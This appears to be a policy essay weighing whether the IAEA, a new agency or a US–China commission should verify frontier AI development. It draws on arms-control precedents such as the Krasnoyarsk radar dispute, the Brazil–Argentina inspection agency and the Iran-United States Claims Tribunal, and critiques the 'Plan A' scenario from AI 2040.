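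Arms control agreements can survive long disputes if both sides still want them. In 1983, American satellites detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, and regular meetings between the two countries failed to settle the matter. Neither country left the treaty over the dispute.

### Keeping the AI task away from the Board

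| Design | Precedent | Problem it avoids | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate governing council inside the IAEA | The International Energy Agency, inside the OECD | Votes by members with no stake in advanced AI | The IAEA still needs a mandate |
| A separate treaty that buys IAEA services | ITER | The Statute and the Board | Two governments must ratify, and someone must build a secretariat |
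| A US–China commission that borrows IAEA staff | The nuclear inspection agency of Brazil and Argentina | Bloc voting and other members' quarrels | The two sides can deadlock |

The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, set up the International Energy Agency in 1974 with its own governing board, which gives large oil consumers more votes. France stayed out until 1992 but did not stop the others. A council for AI could likewise give more weight to countries with more compute. But the precedent fits the IAEA less well, because AI is outside its field, while energy policy was already within the OECD's.

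Brazil and Argentina, which had both pursued secret nuclear programs, created a joint inspection agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects alongside them. This arrangement is a good model for two countries that want to watch each other, although the rivalry between Brazil and Argentina was much milder than the one between the United States and China.

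The IAEA has also directly monitored a bilateral deal. In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze North Korea's plutonium plants, and the agency's inspectors watched the freeze even though North Korea had just quit the agency. Documents published by the Acronym Institute show that the inspectors could monitor the frozen plants but could not fully verify North Korea's original declaration of its nuclear program. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, after the deal broke down.

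A bilateral commission between the US and China is the most plausible of the three designs, because it fits what both governments already do. Washington rejects global bodies but talks to Beijing, and Beijing wants those talks as well as a role for the UN. The commission could recruit IAEA inspectors whom both governments approved. However, Taiwan, South Korea and the other chip suppliers would have no seat, so they might resist giving the commission their records.

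### Whether a new body would do better

The best argument for a new organization is that the existing ones would bring their old disputes into AI oversight. At the IAEA, Iran would vote on the AI budget in the General Conference, and chip inspections in Taiwan would revive the argument over what the agency may call the island. At the WHO, any AI program would face an American grievance about COVID-19 from the start.

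A new organization could also write a membership rule that let Taiwan join. The World Trade Organization admits customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, three weeks after China. Beijing might refuse such an arrangement now, but the IAEA couldn't even offer one without amending its statute.

A new organization would still have to deal with the same great powers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that an "IAEA for AI" would depend on its members' consent, just as the IAEA does. The United States would be no more willing to open its laboratories to inspectors from a new organization than to those from an existing one.

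The new bodies under discussion also tend to leave out either the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that a new agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of US-China rivalry, American chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. China's organization in Shanghai does not include the United States. The IAEA's greatest advantage as a host is that both countries already belong to it.

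Another disadvantage of a new body is the time it takes to set up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the UN to convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, with an initial version by 2028. That would be very fast compared with the IAEA, which opened more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA's model agreement for comprehensive inspections took another thirteen years. The chemical weapons inspectorate is a more encouraging example. A preparatory commission hired and trained its inspectors while governments were still ratifying the treaty, so they began work within about two months of the treaty taking effect.

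### Two rivals inside one agency in 1957

The IAEA's founding is good evidence that bitter rivals can share an organization. Bechhoefer (1959) wrote in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the most significant feature of the negotiations "was that they succeeded". Governments approved the Statute in October 1956, days before Soviet tanks crushed the uprising in Hungary. The Statute needed 18 ratifications, including three from a list of five countries, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could block it alone.

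The Soviet Union took part in the IAEA despite "complete skepticism" about whether the agency would be effective, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2017). *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that the Soviets hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide. China might join an AI body for similar reasons.

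The IAEA's early years went badly. In his memoir *Looking back*, Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, recalls that the Board met six or seven times in 1958, usually for a week, and argued about who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. The Board, he writes, was "not merely politicized, it was polarized". The agency kept busy with technical aid to developing countries and the use of radioisotopes, neither of which the Statute mentions. It made its first inspection only in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

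American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. Between 1964 and 1971 the IAEA introduced two comprehensive inspection systems, and its Board soon needed only two main sessions a year, each lasting two days. It helped that the agency already existed when the two governments found a common interest. This is a reason to set up an AI host before anyone is ready to use it fully.

But that common interest was in inspecting other countries. Eisenhower originally planned for the agency to take over enough American and Soviet nuclear material that neither side could launch a decisive surprise attack. Fischer writes that by 1957 it was clear this would not work. This part of the plan, which would have restrained the two rivals, was the first to fail, and the Soviet Union did not accept IAEA inspections of any of its own sites until 1985.

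The IAEA's founding therefore supports creating a joint AI organization for research, standards or incident alerts. It might also support a US–China effort to stop other countries from building dangerous AI, though India would object to that as it objected to the NPT. It gives much less support for having the IAEA inspect the US and China.

### Plan A and its missing judge

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed design for a US–China regime. In "Plan A", the scenario in its *AI 2040*, the two countries make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies have to publish their AI research so that everyone can see who is doing what. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the project, explains that each government regulates its own companies and the others verify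 what they do, with no global regulator.

Plan A also avoids relying on the Security Council. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity the other has built since the deal began. For example, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could disable the other's with less risk of a world war.

Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. The initial verification equipment would cost several billion dollars, far more than the IAEA spends in a year, so the two governments or their companies would have to pay for it, no matter who did the inspections. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

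*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release, and American regulators want the work stopped. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi gives way. The review argues that neither government is likely to put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether a training method was dangerous.

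One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that case-by-case bargaining with full transparency would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it does not answer the point about getting governments to sign. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the related criticism that outside evaluators can give a regulator knowledge but not legitimacy or a way to settle disputes.

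The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal is a precedent for filling the gap. The two governments set it up in The Hague in 1981 as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and the other three come from third countries. It has closed thousands of cases, most of them brought by American citizens and companies against Iran, although the two governments have no diplomatic relations. The Americans who won received their awards from Iranian money already held in a special account. A similar panel could rule on whether six missing weeks of records were a breach. Governments give up money more easily than military advantage, so the panel should have a narrow job and a short deadline.

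*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a stricter design. It concedes that the plan would give up the American lead in AI, risk exposing secrets through verification and impose costs on industry, but argues that avoiding a race to superintelligence justifies these drawbacks. The present US government has given no sign that it agrees.

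### Signs to watch

| Where to look | A host has become more acceptable if | Less acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | The two governments define an incident or let a third party keep the record | An alert goes unanswered |
| IAEA dues | Both countries pay early in the year | The agency runs short of cash again |
| IAEA Board | Russia or China supports a critical finding against a partner, or an American ally opposes Washington over one | Votes follow alliances even more closely |
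| Next IAEA director general (Rafael Grossi's term ends in December 2027) | Washington and Beijing back the same candidate | They fight over the choice |
| Test ban treaty | The United States and China let each other's experts visit their test sites | Washington withdraws its signature, or either country tests |
| WHO | The United States pays its arrears before May 2027 | Congress repeals the 1948 law that authorized membership |
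| American law | The government gains the power to demand training records | Congress forbids sharing them with foreign inspectors |

Payments and access are better evidence of a government's support than speeches, because they require it to give something up. If the United States or China asked the IAEA to study AI verification, that would be a modest but new step.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification methods that both countries can trust. If the two governments let each other's engineers test a monitoring device in one working data center, they would be allowing more than either has so far offered any of the three organizations.
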